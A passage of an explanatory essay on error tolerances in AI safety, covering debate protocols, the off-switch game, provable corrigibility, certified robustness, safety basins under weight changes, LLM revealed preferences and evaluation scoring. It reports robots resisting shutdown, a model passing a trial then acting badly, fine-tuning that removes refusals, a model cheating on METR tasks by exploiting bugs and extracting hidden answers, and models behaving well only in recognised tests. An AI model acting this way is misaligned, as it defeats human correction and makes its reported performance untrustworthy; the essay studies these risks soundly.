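q·2³ᑫ·n·d²/η²,

where q is the number of subclaims per round, n is the length of the input and η is the allowed error in the rewards. For 95% accuracy, η has to be 0.0000024. With six subclaims per round, as in the drug example, the expression comes to about 7 × 10¹⁸ times n, before an unstated constant factor. A trained estimator might need far less, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

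Stability reduces the number of debates needed for training. In ordinary recursive debate with six subclaims and five rounds, an opponent that picks subclaims at random finds a single hidden flaw about once in 7,776 debates. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024, debates.

### An error in the first version

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the first version in June 2025, and its main theorem was wrong. According to a footnote in the July 2026 revision, the mistake was in the definition of stability. The definition limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, which takes account of what is known about other subclaims, when it should have limited changes in the marginal probability of the subclaim on its own. Three new authors found and corrected the error.

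The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a random quarter of the supporting studies are all wrong. Each study is then wrong with probability 1%, but once a few have turned out wrong, the chance that the next one is wrong is about 25%. A definition that kept every conditional probability near 1% would exclude this pattern, even though it is the worst one for a majority vote. The prover in the revised protocol challenges the marginal probability of one subclaim at a time, so its challenges would not prevent this pattern.

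A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, criticises a different part of the first version, which achieved stability through a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. That version's authors conceded that the protocol could not verify this independence. The post's author says no specialist in debate has checked the argument. In any case, the revised definition allows any correlation between errors, and a two-thirds majority still has a ρ of 4.

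Barnes also replied to the first version, writing in a comment on the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, that she was "really impressed by the technical work". The revision thanks her for probing the stability requirement.

Stability covers errors in the estimator's probabilities, but the theorem assumes that the human judge's verdicts are correct. Irving therefore asks separately whether training for debate produces something close to the long process of human reasoning that debate is meant to speed up, and whether every slightly altered version of that process is safe. Systematic human bias can make some of these versions unsafe, however well the debaters are trained.

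### The off-switch game

People may also need to stop a system whose behaviour they have misjudged. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses Soares and colleagues' definition of a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when a robot benefits from leaving its off switch usable. The robot aims to maximise value for a person. It is considering an action worth U to that person, but it does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

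Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 80% and −2 with probability 20%. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.8, because the person prevents the bad outcome. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.8 − 1.2e, which is better than acting at once if e is below one third.

That margin depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is 99% sure the action is good, it waits only if the person makes mistakes less than 2% of the time. If it is completely sure, any chance of a mistake removes the incentive to wait.

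Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an exact condition for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot).

The slope measures how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value. If the person presses the switch at random, the slope is zero, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. A designer could make the robot wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but the robot would then produce less value.

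### A sign error in the reward

This condition allows for mistakes by the person but assumes that the robot's own beliefs are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which they may be wrong. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the person, who knows which it is, advises the robot. There is a 10% chance that a programming error gives the robot the formula 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot prefers the risky option whatever the person advises.

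In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. Even with the best advice, the average result is about −1.05. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. The average is positive only if the probability of a fault is below about 6%.

The counterexample uses a large numerical error. If the coefficient of θ were −30 instead of −52, the robot would still rate the risky option as bad when θ is 1, and it would accept shutdown. The incentive to obey disappears only when the coefficient rises above about −2, an error of 96%. A sign error can be a single character in a program but changes the coefficient by 200%, so whether it looks small depends on whether one measures the change in the code or in the reward.

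Carey considers several remedies:

- **Forcing the robot to obey the switch.** The average result rises to 0.9, but fails again if the robot can avoid the states in which the switch works.
- **Rewarding shutdown.** With a large enough reward the robot always shuts down, including when it is working correctly, so it produces no value.
- **Compensating the robot for shutdown.** The robot gets whatever it expected to earn by continuing. It then accepts the switch if avoiding it costs slightly more than nothing, and avoids it if doing so brings the slightest benefit. At exact indifference, the margin is zero.

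Monitoring the robot's predictions can fail as well. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot follow orders for a trial period and then act on its own only if its model had predicted those orders accurately. Carey imagines a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts perfectly that the person will choose this action, so it passes the trial, and afterwards it always carries out the bad version.

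*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that, even without a programming error, a robot that infers a person's goal from behaviour can remain uncertain about that goal when an action is best under two different goals.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, rather than on the whole system being free of critical errors. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module.

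### Five ranked utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to make corrigibility tolerate errors by giving an agent five utilities, which are numerical scores like rewards. The agent maximises their weighted sum, in which the safety utilities have larger weights than the task utility. The table shows one possible choice of weights when task values lie between −1 and 1, so B = 1.

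| Utility | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the person's decision, −1 for acting or shutting down without it | 1 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch stays usable, down to −1 | 0.5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all the agent's statements are true, −1 otherwise | 0.3 |
| Low impact | 0 if future options are preserved, down to −1 | 0.1 |
| Task | between −B and B | 0.01 |

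Three gaps measure the least the agent can lose by misbehaving. If it acts without waiting, it loses 2 in deference, which has weight 1. It could gain at most 0.6 from truthfulness, 0.1 from low impact and 0.02 from the task, so the first gap is 2 − 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.02 = 1.28. By the same reasoning, the gap for lying is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.48. If every harmful impact gets a penalty of at least 0.5, which Nayebi writes as c_min = −0.5, the third gap is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.03. If some harmful impacts had a penalty of 0.2 or less, the third gap would not be positive and the theorem would not apply.

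Nayebi proves that for a single decision

failure probability ≤ C·ε,

where failure means that the agent doesn't wait, lies or causes an avoidable impact. C is the sum of the gaps' reciprocals:

C = 1/1.28 + 1/0.48 + 1/0.03 ≈ 36.

The error ε is the planning error plus four times the model error. Planning error is the agent's regret, and model error is the largest difference between the learned utility and the true one. To keep the failure probability below 1%, ε has to be below 0.0003, so even if planning is perfect, the model error has to be below 0.00007.

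The proof replaces every failure with correct behaviour. If the agent has probability P of acting without waiting, making it wait raises its utility by at least 1.28P. An agent with a small planning error cannot have missed a large gain, so P must be small.

The factor of four is larger than necessary. Nayebi defines planning error using the true utility, so that error alone bounds P. A developer would have to measure planning error against the learned utility, and the same argument then gives a bound of planning error plus twice the model error.

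Better weights also reduce C. Almost all of C comes from the smallest gap, and raising the low-impact weight from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces C from 36 to 16. But with the deference weight fixed at 1 and the same minimum penalty, no choice of weights brings C below 8. Even at C = 8, a 1% failure probability requires ε to be at most about 0.00125.

### Which errors the single figure hides

The formula treats all model errors alike, although some are harmless. The gaps already subtract the task's full range, so a wrong task utility that stays between −B and B cannot make the agent act without waiting, lie or cause avoidable impact. Reversing the task utility's sign, as in Carey's example, could change the total utility by 0.02, about 290 times the permitted model error, but these safety properties would still hold. Control engineers use structured margins to avoid the same problem.

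A mistake in a safety utility is more serious. If the learned truthfulness utility classifies one false statement as true, it gives +1 instead of −1, so the weighted total is wrong by 0.6, nearly 9,000 times the permitted error. The theorem limits the largest error over all possible histories, so the learned utility would have to classify every possible statement correctly.

Nayebi's abstract describes a weaker requirement, that each utility is learned to within a small mean-squared error. Both theorems assume a worst-case limit on the error, and the paper does not connect the two. A truthfulness utility that misjudges one history in a million has a mean-squared error of only 0.000004 but a worst-case error of 2. Training and testing can estimate the mean-squared error on a sample, but they cannot establish a worst-case limit for every possible history.

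The single-decision proof could be changed to rely on a weaker assumption, because it uses the worst-case limit only to bound average errors under the agent's own policy and the corrected versions of that policy. The conclusion would still follow if the average absolute error on histories from those policies were below 0.00007. The truthfulness utility could then be wrong on about one history in 8,700, if the other utilities were exact. As with proxy rewards, low error on the original training data would not be enough.

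### Agents that take many steps

When an agent takes several steps, correcting a failure now can lower its later rewards. Nayebi's multi-step theorem therefore requires every gap to be larger than

2Mγ/(1 − γ),

where M is the largest possible reward in one step and γ is the discount factor. With the weights above, M is 1.91 and the smallest gap is 0.03, so γ has to be below 0.008. The agent would have to value a reward one step later at less than 1% of an immediate one.

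γ must be below 1/9 whatever the weights, because the first four weights must be in decreasing order, which makes M more than four times the low-impact weight, and the third gap is less than that weight. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards when γ is larger. But if clipping limits every step's total reward to between −M and M, no gap can exceed 2M, so the condition still fails once γ reaches 1/2, and agents that plan far ahead commonly use values such as 0.99.

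When the discount factor is small, an agent with a small planning error might still fail often at later steps, because a failure at step t reduces its total utility by only γᵗ times the gap. With γ = 0.005 and the weights above, keeping the failure probability below 1% requires a total error below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ over two steps and about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ over ten.

The theorem also bounds gradual loss of control, represented by a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If none of the three failures occurs, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ during T steps is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9 and T = 100, this bound is 99.6%, so it guarantees very little.

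The last part of each theorem concerns whether the agent benefits people at all. For a single decision, suppose that the task is worth 0.5 on average when no failure occurs and that the person switches the agent off whenever its action would do more harm than shutdown. The average benefit is then guaranteed not to be negative if ε is at most 0.009. The multi-step version compares the agent with immediate shutdown and allows shutdown to be worth as much as B at every step. The agent can then satisfy the condition only by earning B, the most it can earn, at every step, and the formula gives an error tolerance of zero in that case.

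## Can tolerance be measured on a trained model?

The proofs about debate and shutdown give tolerances for idealised agents. A trained neural network can have billions of weights, set by training rather than by hand, so engineers have to find its tolerance afterwards. The strongest result they can get is a certificate, a proof that no error up to a stated size changes the conclusion. Sampling is weaker because it covers only the errors tested. Economists have also developed a backward error for choices, which measures how far an agent's decisions are from serving some consistent goal.

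### Neural controllers with a certified margin

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, trained small neural networks to control a flexible rod on a cart while guaranteeing a disk margin, which covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. They required a margin of 0.353, which allows the plant's gain to change by any factor between 0.70 and 1.43, or its phase to shift by up to 20 degrees. Both tolerances are smaller than the factor of 2 and 45 degrees in typical design rules.

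The certificate treats the network's nonlinear parts as model errors. Each of the network's 16 activation functions turns an input v into an output w that lies between 0 and v, so w(v − w) is never negative. A similar inequality limits the error in the plant. Software searches for an energy-like function of the state that cannot increase in any motion these inequalities allow. If it finds one, the loop is stable for every permitted error. After each training step, the software repeats this test and replaces a network that fails with a nearby one that passes.

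The certified network earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000. A linear controller with the same guarantee earned about 1,500, and networks without a guarantee earned about 3,000.

Junnarkar and colleagues trained the network on a simulation of the flexible rod but certified it on a simpler model with a rigid rod. Their equations imply that at the rod's resonance, near 244 radians per second, the flexible rod responds about 32 times as strongly as the rigid one. (This figure uses the standard stiffness of steel because the published exponent has the wrong sign.) The certificate allows a factor of at most 1.43, so it does not cover the simulated rod, even though the controller worked in the simulation. Covering it would require a perturbation class that allows much larger errors at high frequencies.

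### Lipschitz bounds

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. For a classifier, this constant gives a stability margin. If the top class leads the next by 3 points and this lead has a Lipschitz constant of 6, no input change smaller than 0.5 can overturn the answer.

A simple upper bound multiplies the largest stretching factors of the network's layers, but it can be far too high. Consider the function

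f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. As a network, it has two layers that each stretch by at most √2, so the simple bound is 2. The first layer sends any change in x equally to both units, while the second layer responds most strongly when the units change in opposite directions. Both layers therefore cannot reach their maximum together. If ten copies of this network feed into one another, the simple bound is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

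LipSDP, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) credits to Fazlyab and colleagues, uses a tool from robust control to avoid much of this waste. It assumes only that each activation function has a slope between 0 and 1, and finds the smallest bound that can be proved with a particular matrix inequality. For the two-layer example, that bound is exactly 1.

The matrix grows with the number of layers, so LipSDP needs a lot of computation for deep networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses methods that work through the layers one at a time. One of them, ECLipsE, uses an amount of memory that does not grow with depth.

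### Randomised smoothing

For larger networks, engineers can certify a modified classifier instead of the original. The modified classifier adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the original network picks most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The answer cannot change within a radius of

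R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here p_A is the probability of the most common class under noise, and p_B is the probability of the second most common class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

To see where this comes from, picture the noisy copies of an input as a cloud. The original network assigns 90% of the cloud to class A, and nothing else about the network is known. When the input moves by a distance d, the cloud moves with it. In the worst case, the other 10% lies entirely on the side the cloud moves towards, behind a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. After the move, the probability of class A is

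Φ(1.28 − d/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. It falls to one half when d is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. A network with exactly this flat boundary could exist, so no one can prove a larger radius from the same probabilities.

The probabilities are estimates. If all 100,000 noisy copies fall in class A, then with 99.9% confidence p_A is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. More noise increases this limit but also makes the input harder to recognise.

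ImageNet is a large collection of photographs used to test classifiers. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that their smoothed classifier labeled 49% of ImageNet's test images correctly and was certified to keep those labels under any change smaller than 0.5. They also reported that no other certified method had proved feasible on images of this size.

### What a radius says about meaning

A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Brightening the whole picture by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves it a distance of 1.5, three times the certified radius. No viewer would notice the change. Adding a faint grey dot one pixel wide keeps the picture inside the radius, but on a price tag that dot could be a decimal point. The certificate would then guarantee that the classifier keeps its original answer, which is now wrong.

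*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, since ordinary Gaussian noise gives only a ball, which treats all directions equally. A designer still has to decide which changes to an input preserve its meaning.

Text makes the problem harder because inserting "not" can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve the meaning. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) say it is intractable to fully certify a model over sequences of tokens, the word fragments it reads. Their approximate analysis covers swapping a token for one with a similar internal representation, such as the same word without its leading space. Only a small fraction of swaps are this harmless, and the analysis does not cover changes that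 split the text into different tokens.

### The safety basin

Changes to a model's weights are easier to measure than changes to meaning. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how far a language model's weights can move before the model stops refusing harmful requests. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each model, they drew a random direction and scaled it in each layer so that one unit equalled the size of that layer's weights. They moved the weights along this direction in 20 steps. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase.

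Near the original weights, all four models refused about as often as before, but further out refusal collapsed abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin, and report that changes larger than half the size of the weights broke the models completely.

Peng and colleagues summarise each basin in a score called VISAGE, the average percentage of requests the model refuses when its weights are randomly changed by up to half their size. LLaMA2-7B-chat scores 85, and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scores 73 in one table and 77 in another. The score is not a margin, because the average in its formula leaves out points where the model refuses nothing, so a narrow basin with a sharp edge can score as high as a wide one. They describe it as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model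 receives before each conversation. Removing it from one version of Mistral-7B lowered the model's score from 74 to 21.

Further training can still make a model in a basin unsafe. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned on 10 harmful examples, the success rate of 520 harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 85% for LLaMA2 and from 2.5% to 89% for Vicuna. When they used 100 harmful examples and added 100 safe ones, the models stayed in the basin and the rate was below 2%. They conclude that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance, but a difference of 4 percentage points between two models is weak evidence for this.

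### Random changes and chosen ones

A model can withstand large random changes to its weights and still fail after a little training, because random changes rarely point in a harmful direction. Suppose that refusal fails once the weights have moved a certain distance in one particular direction. In a space with N dimensions, a random change of length r moves the weights only about r/√N in that direction. For 7 billion weights, √N is about 84,000, so a random change typically has to be about 84,000 times as long as a change made directly in that direction to have the same effect. Each fine-tuning step follows the gradient of the training objective, so its direction is not random.

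Chen, Wei and colleagues compared random directions with the worst direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Testing as few as 44 random directions without a failure would justify that claim, which gives no information about the worst direction. When they searched for the worst direction, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

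Real fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The developer's further training of Qwen2.5-7B behaved much like a random change. Training on a general set of instructions produced a narrower basin, and training on harmful examples quickly destroyed the model's ability to refuse, while its other abilities survived.

Peng and colleagues found that abilities such as mathematics decline gradually as the weights move, but Chen, Wei and colleagues found basins for these abilities too. Part of the flatness in these basins comes from scoring each answer as right or wrong. When Chen, Wei and colleagues instead used the probabilities that the model assigned to answers, the curve was smooth. A flat score can therefore hide a gradual loss of margin, just as checking only for stability did in the one-state loop.

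Other successors measure safety along the directions that training actually takes. *LoX* (2025) plotted safety along fine-tuning directions and found one version of LLaMA-2-7B in a narrow valley that training on harmless data could push it out of. Moving the weights further in the direction of safety training brought the model to a flatter region. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the region where successful attacks stay below a set limit, and tries to keep fine-tuning inside it.

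Adding random noise to a model's weights before it answers can also produce a certificate against deliberately chosen changes to those weights. This is randomised smoothing applied to weights instead of inputs. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.003. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance d, this average is still at least Φ(1.28 − d/0.003).

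This bound falls to one half at d = 0.0038. The noise has a length of about 250, because it changes all 7 billion weights. The certified distance is about 65,000 times smaller than the random changes the model tolerates. A change of that size, spread evenly, would alter each weight by less than one ten-millionth. Chen, Wei and colleagues call the guarantee loose and show that it improves in proportion to σ. They also trained a small model (127 million weights) with noise added to the weights throughout training, and it lost less of its earlier ability when later fine-tuned than models trained in other ways.

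### The smallest change that makes choices consistent

Tests of refusal require someone to specify the right behaviour in advance. Economists can instead test whether an agent's choices are consistent with some goal. They record what the agent buys at different prices and check whether there is a utility function (a numerical score for each bundle of goods) under which every purchase was the best the agent could afford.

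Suppose an agent has 10 to spend each time:

| Prices of the two goods | Bundle chosen | Cost of chosen bundle | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |

In the first row, the agent could have bought (2, 4) with 2 left over, so it seems to prefer (4, 2). In the second row, it could have bought (4, 2) with 2 left over, so it seems to prefer (2, 4). No utility function that increases with each good explains both choices.

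Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction e for which the choices are consistent when each chosen bundle only has to be at least as good as the bundles costing at most e times the budget. Here the contradiction disappears once both budgets are cut from 10 to 8, so the index is 0.8. The choices then fit a utility function equal to the smaller of 2x + y and x + 2y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. Both chosen bundles have a utility of 8, and in each case the agent could have reached that utility by spending 8 instead of 10.

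The index works like a backward error, since 1 minus the index is the adjustment needed to explain the choices. Like the residual check in numerical analysis, it uses only the answers already obtained. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) calls it arguably the most common measure of departures from rationality. Its minor flaw is that it can equal 1 for inconsistent choices if a bundle costs exactly the whole budget. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proves that suitably randomised prices avoid this problem with probability 1 if the agent always spends its whole budget.

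### What the index shows about language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of random prices. They repeated this 100 times in each of four settings: risky assets, payments now or in a month, payments to oneself or someone else, and food. They also ran the experiment with 347 people. To check that their test could detect inconsistency, they simulated agents that chose at random, and 99.9% of them failed it.

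| Average index | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, choosing from 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

For the third row, the researchers changed only "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". The same bundles were available, but in the social setting the adjustment needed to explain the model's choices rose from 0.3% to 30%. People's choices also became less consistent, but by a smaller amount. A high index therefore depends on how the question is asked as well as on the model.

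Newer models also score well on standard versions of the test. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports averages of 1.000 for GPT and DeepSeek models, 0.980 for Qwen and 0.953 for Llama on risky choices, compared with 0.881 to 0.980 in experiments with people. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that although models were coherent about the economic content of investment choices, irrelevant features could still change which portfolio they ranked higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that results on this kind of test vary with the prompt, model, version and domain.

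A perfect score on the index does not show that a model has the intended goal. In the social setting, an agent that keeps every point for itself and one that gives every point away both score 1. Andrews argues that a model could pass any test of this kind and still have arbitrary aims.

The index measures the distance to the best-fitting utility function. If someone can write down the intended function, the same calculation gives the distance to that one. Suppose the agent in the example was meant to collect as many complete pairs of the two goods as possible. Each of its bundles contains two pairs, which it could have bought for 6 instead of 10, so its efficiency is 0.6 for this goal, compared with 0.8 for the best-fitting function. If it was meant to collect only the first good, its efficiency is 0.2, because in the second row it could have bought the same two units for 2.

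Experiments with recent models show consistency and unintended preferences growing together. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models repeatedly choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The tasks had no prices, so the researchers measured inconsistency by how often a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models had fewer of these cycles, but they were also more likely to pick the shorter version of a tedious task. Across all 20 models, questions were much less popular if an honest answer would be unwelcome. In the fitted statistical model, this feature lowers the chance of choosing a question over an otherwise similar one from 50% to about 14%.

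## How should the size of the assumed error be chosen and reported?

A margin has to be compared with an estimate of the actual error. The one-state loop tolerates an error of 0.8 in its parameter, which is more than enough if engineers know the parameter to within 0.1 but too little if they know it only to within 1.

### Margins fixed in advance

Aviation authorities avoid part of the problem by requiring every design to have a standard margin, usually 6 decibels of gain (a factor of 2) and 45 degrees of phase. A US Air Force specification set these figures for piloted aircraft in June 1975. The Department of Defense replaced it in 2008 with *Flight Control Systems*, which was closed to new designs from the day it appeared and referred them to an industry standard, SAE AS94900.

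The 1975 requirement varies with the kind of motion. At normal operating speeds, it is 6 decibels of gain and 45 degrees of phase for most motions of the aircraft as a whole. It falls to 4.5 decibels and 30 degrees for very slow motions and rises to 8 decibels and 60 degrees for vibrations of the structure, which are harder to model. It is lower at speeds beyond the normal range. Under a companion paragraph on sensitivity, the contractor must also estimate how much gain and phase will vary in service, for a chosen probability that the real variation will exceed the estimate.

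In a system with several feedback paths, the test varies one path at a time and holds the others at their nominal values. The spinning satellite would pass this test easily, but simultaneous errors of 10% in opposite directions make it unstable.

### Error bounds from test data

Engineers can also measure the model's error by testing several units. They record each unit's frequency response, subtract the model's response, and divide the difference by the model's response. They then draw a simple curve above the largest relative error at each frequency. The controller passes if this curve stays below 1/|T|, the relative error that the loop tolerates.

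The plant, error curve and two controllers that appeared earlier come from NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025). Evaluating their formulas at three frequencies shows where the faster controller fails.

| Frequency (radians per second) | Assumed model error | Slow controller tolerates | Fast controller tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 102% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 347% | 99% |
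| 200 | 995% | 3,320% | 701% |

An error curve estimated from test data depends on how many units the engineers tested. If they tested 19 units and the next one comes from the same production process, its error at a given frequency has a 5% chance of exceeding the largest they saw. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of all units stay below the largest observed error at that frequency, they would have to test 299 units.

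### Models that the data cannot rule out

Economists have only one history of an economy to learn from, so they can't test 299 units. Hansen and Sargent, in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, study decision makers who know their model is an approximation and want decisions that still work if it is somewhat wrong. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use the statistical theory of detection to set the size of the assumed error. The decision maker should worry about a model if it could not be reliably distinguished from the nominal one using the available data.

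Suppose that either a nominal model or an alternative model produced the data, and an analyst picks the one that makes the data more probable. The analyst can wrongly reject the nominal model or wrongly accept it. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* defines the overall detection-error probability as the average of these two error rates. It is 50% when the data don't help distinguish the models and close to zero when the models are easy to tell apart.

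The one-state loop gives a small example. Engineers set the state to 1, let the controller act once and record the next state. The nominal model predicts 0.2, and a plant whose parameter is too high by d gives 0.2 + d. Each reading also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the average of n readings has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The analyst picks whichever prediction is closer to this average and is wrong if noise moves the average by more than d/2 in the wrong direction. Both kinds of mistake are equally likely, which gives

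detection-error probability = Φ(−d·√n/2),

where Φ again converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

Suppose the engineers decide to guard against every model with a detection-error probability of at least 10%.

| Readings | Detection-error probability for an unstable plant (d = 0.8) | Largest error to guard against | Within the margin of 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 1.28 | No |
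| 10 | 10.3% | 0.81 | No |
| 25 | 2.3% | 0.51 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.26 | Yes |

With a limit of 10%, the data from 10 readings leave room for a plant that the controller can't stabilise, but the data from 25 readings don't. With a more cautious limit of 1%, the engineers would have to guard against errors of up to 0.93 even after 25 readings, which is again more than the margin.

More data help only if they are informative about the error. If the engineers had started each trial from a state of 0.01 instead of 1, the two predictions would have been a hundred times closer together, and the engineers would have needed 250,000 readings to learn as much as they did from 25. Some misspecification can't be detected even with infinite samples, as in one of the equilibria that Hansen and Sargent construct. Watching a person in a single environment also can't reveal shaping terms in their reward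 function. The detection-error probability stays at 50% however long someone watches, so the method gives no limit on the size of these terms.

### One model and three scoring rules

AI evaluators have begun to report how much their results depend on their assumptions. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The horizon is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

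GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
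|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of about 24 or more. The standard method's confidence interval excludes both of the other estimates because it covers only the uncertainty that remains once the rule is fixed. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, between 5 and 40" would miss the largest source of uncertainty.

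METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is therefore less sensitive to how cheating is scored, but it depends on those benchmark scores and that trend. A margin would be how far above the trend the model would have to be to change METR's conclusion, but METR doesn't report this.

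An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, comes closer to stating a perturbation class. METR had found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks. It then judged that the new model was such an increment, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. The report thus describes in words which changes the earlier finding covers, but nobody can yet say how large a change in training incentives would fall outside it.

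### Tolerances in safety cases and developer frameworks

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training frontier models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the approach would be enough, but thought full implementation would be far ahead of current practice.

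One of the guidelines is that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. This could become a tolerance. Suppose that a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and behaves in the others as it would in real use. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is the observed rate divided by 1 − r. The true rate is therefore 1.25 times the observed one if the model recognises 20% of tests, and 10 times if it recognises 90%. A developer could calculate the largest acceptable r from the rate of misbehaviour it is willing to accept, as long as it also reported how it detects recognition and how often it fails to detect it.

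By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. If one layer fails, the others are supposed to limit the harm, so the argument depends on how often several layers fail together. Even a small correlation between failures can matter a lot, as it did with the self-driving car's two sensors. To state a tolerance, OpenAI would need to say how strongly the failures could be correlated before the protections stopped being sufficient.

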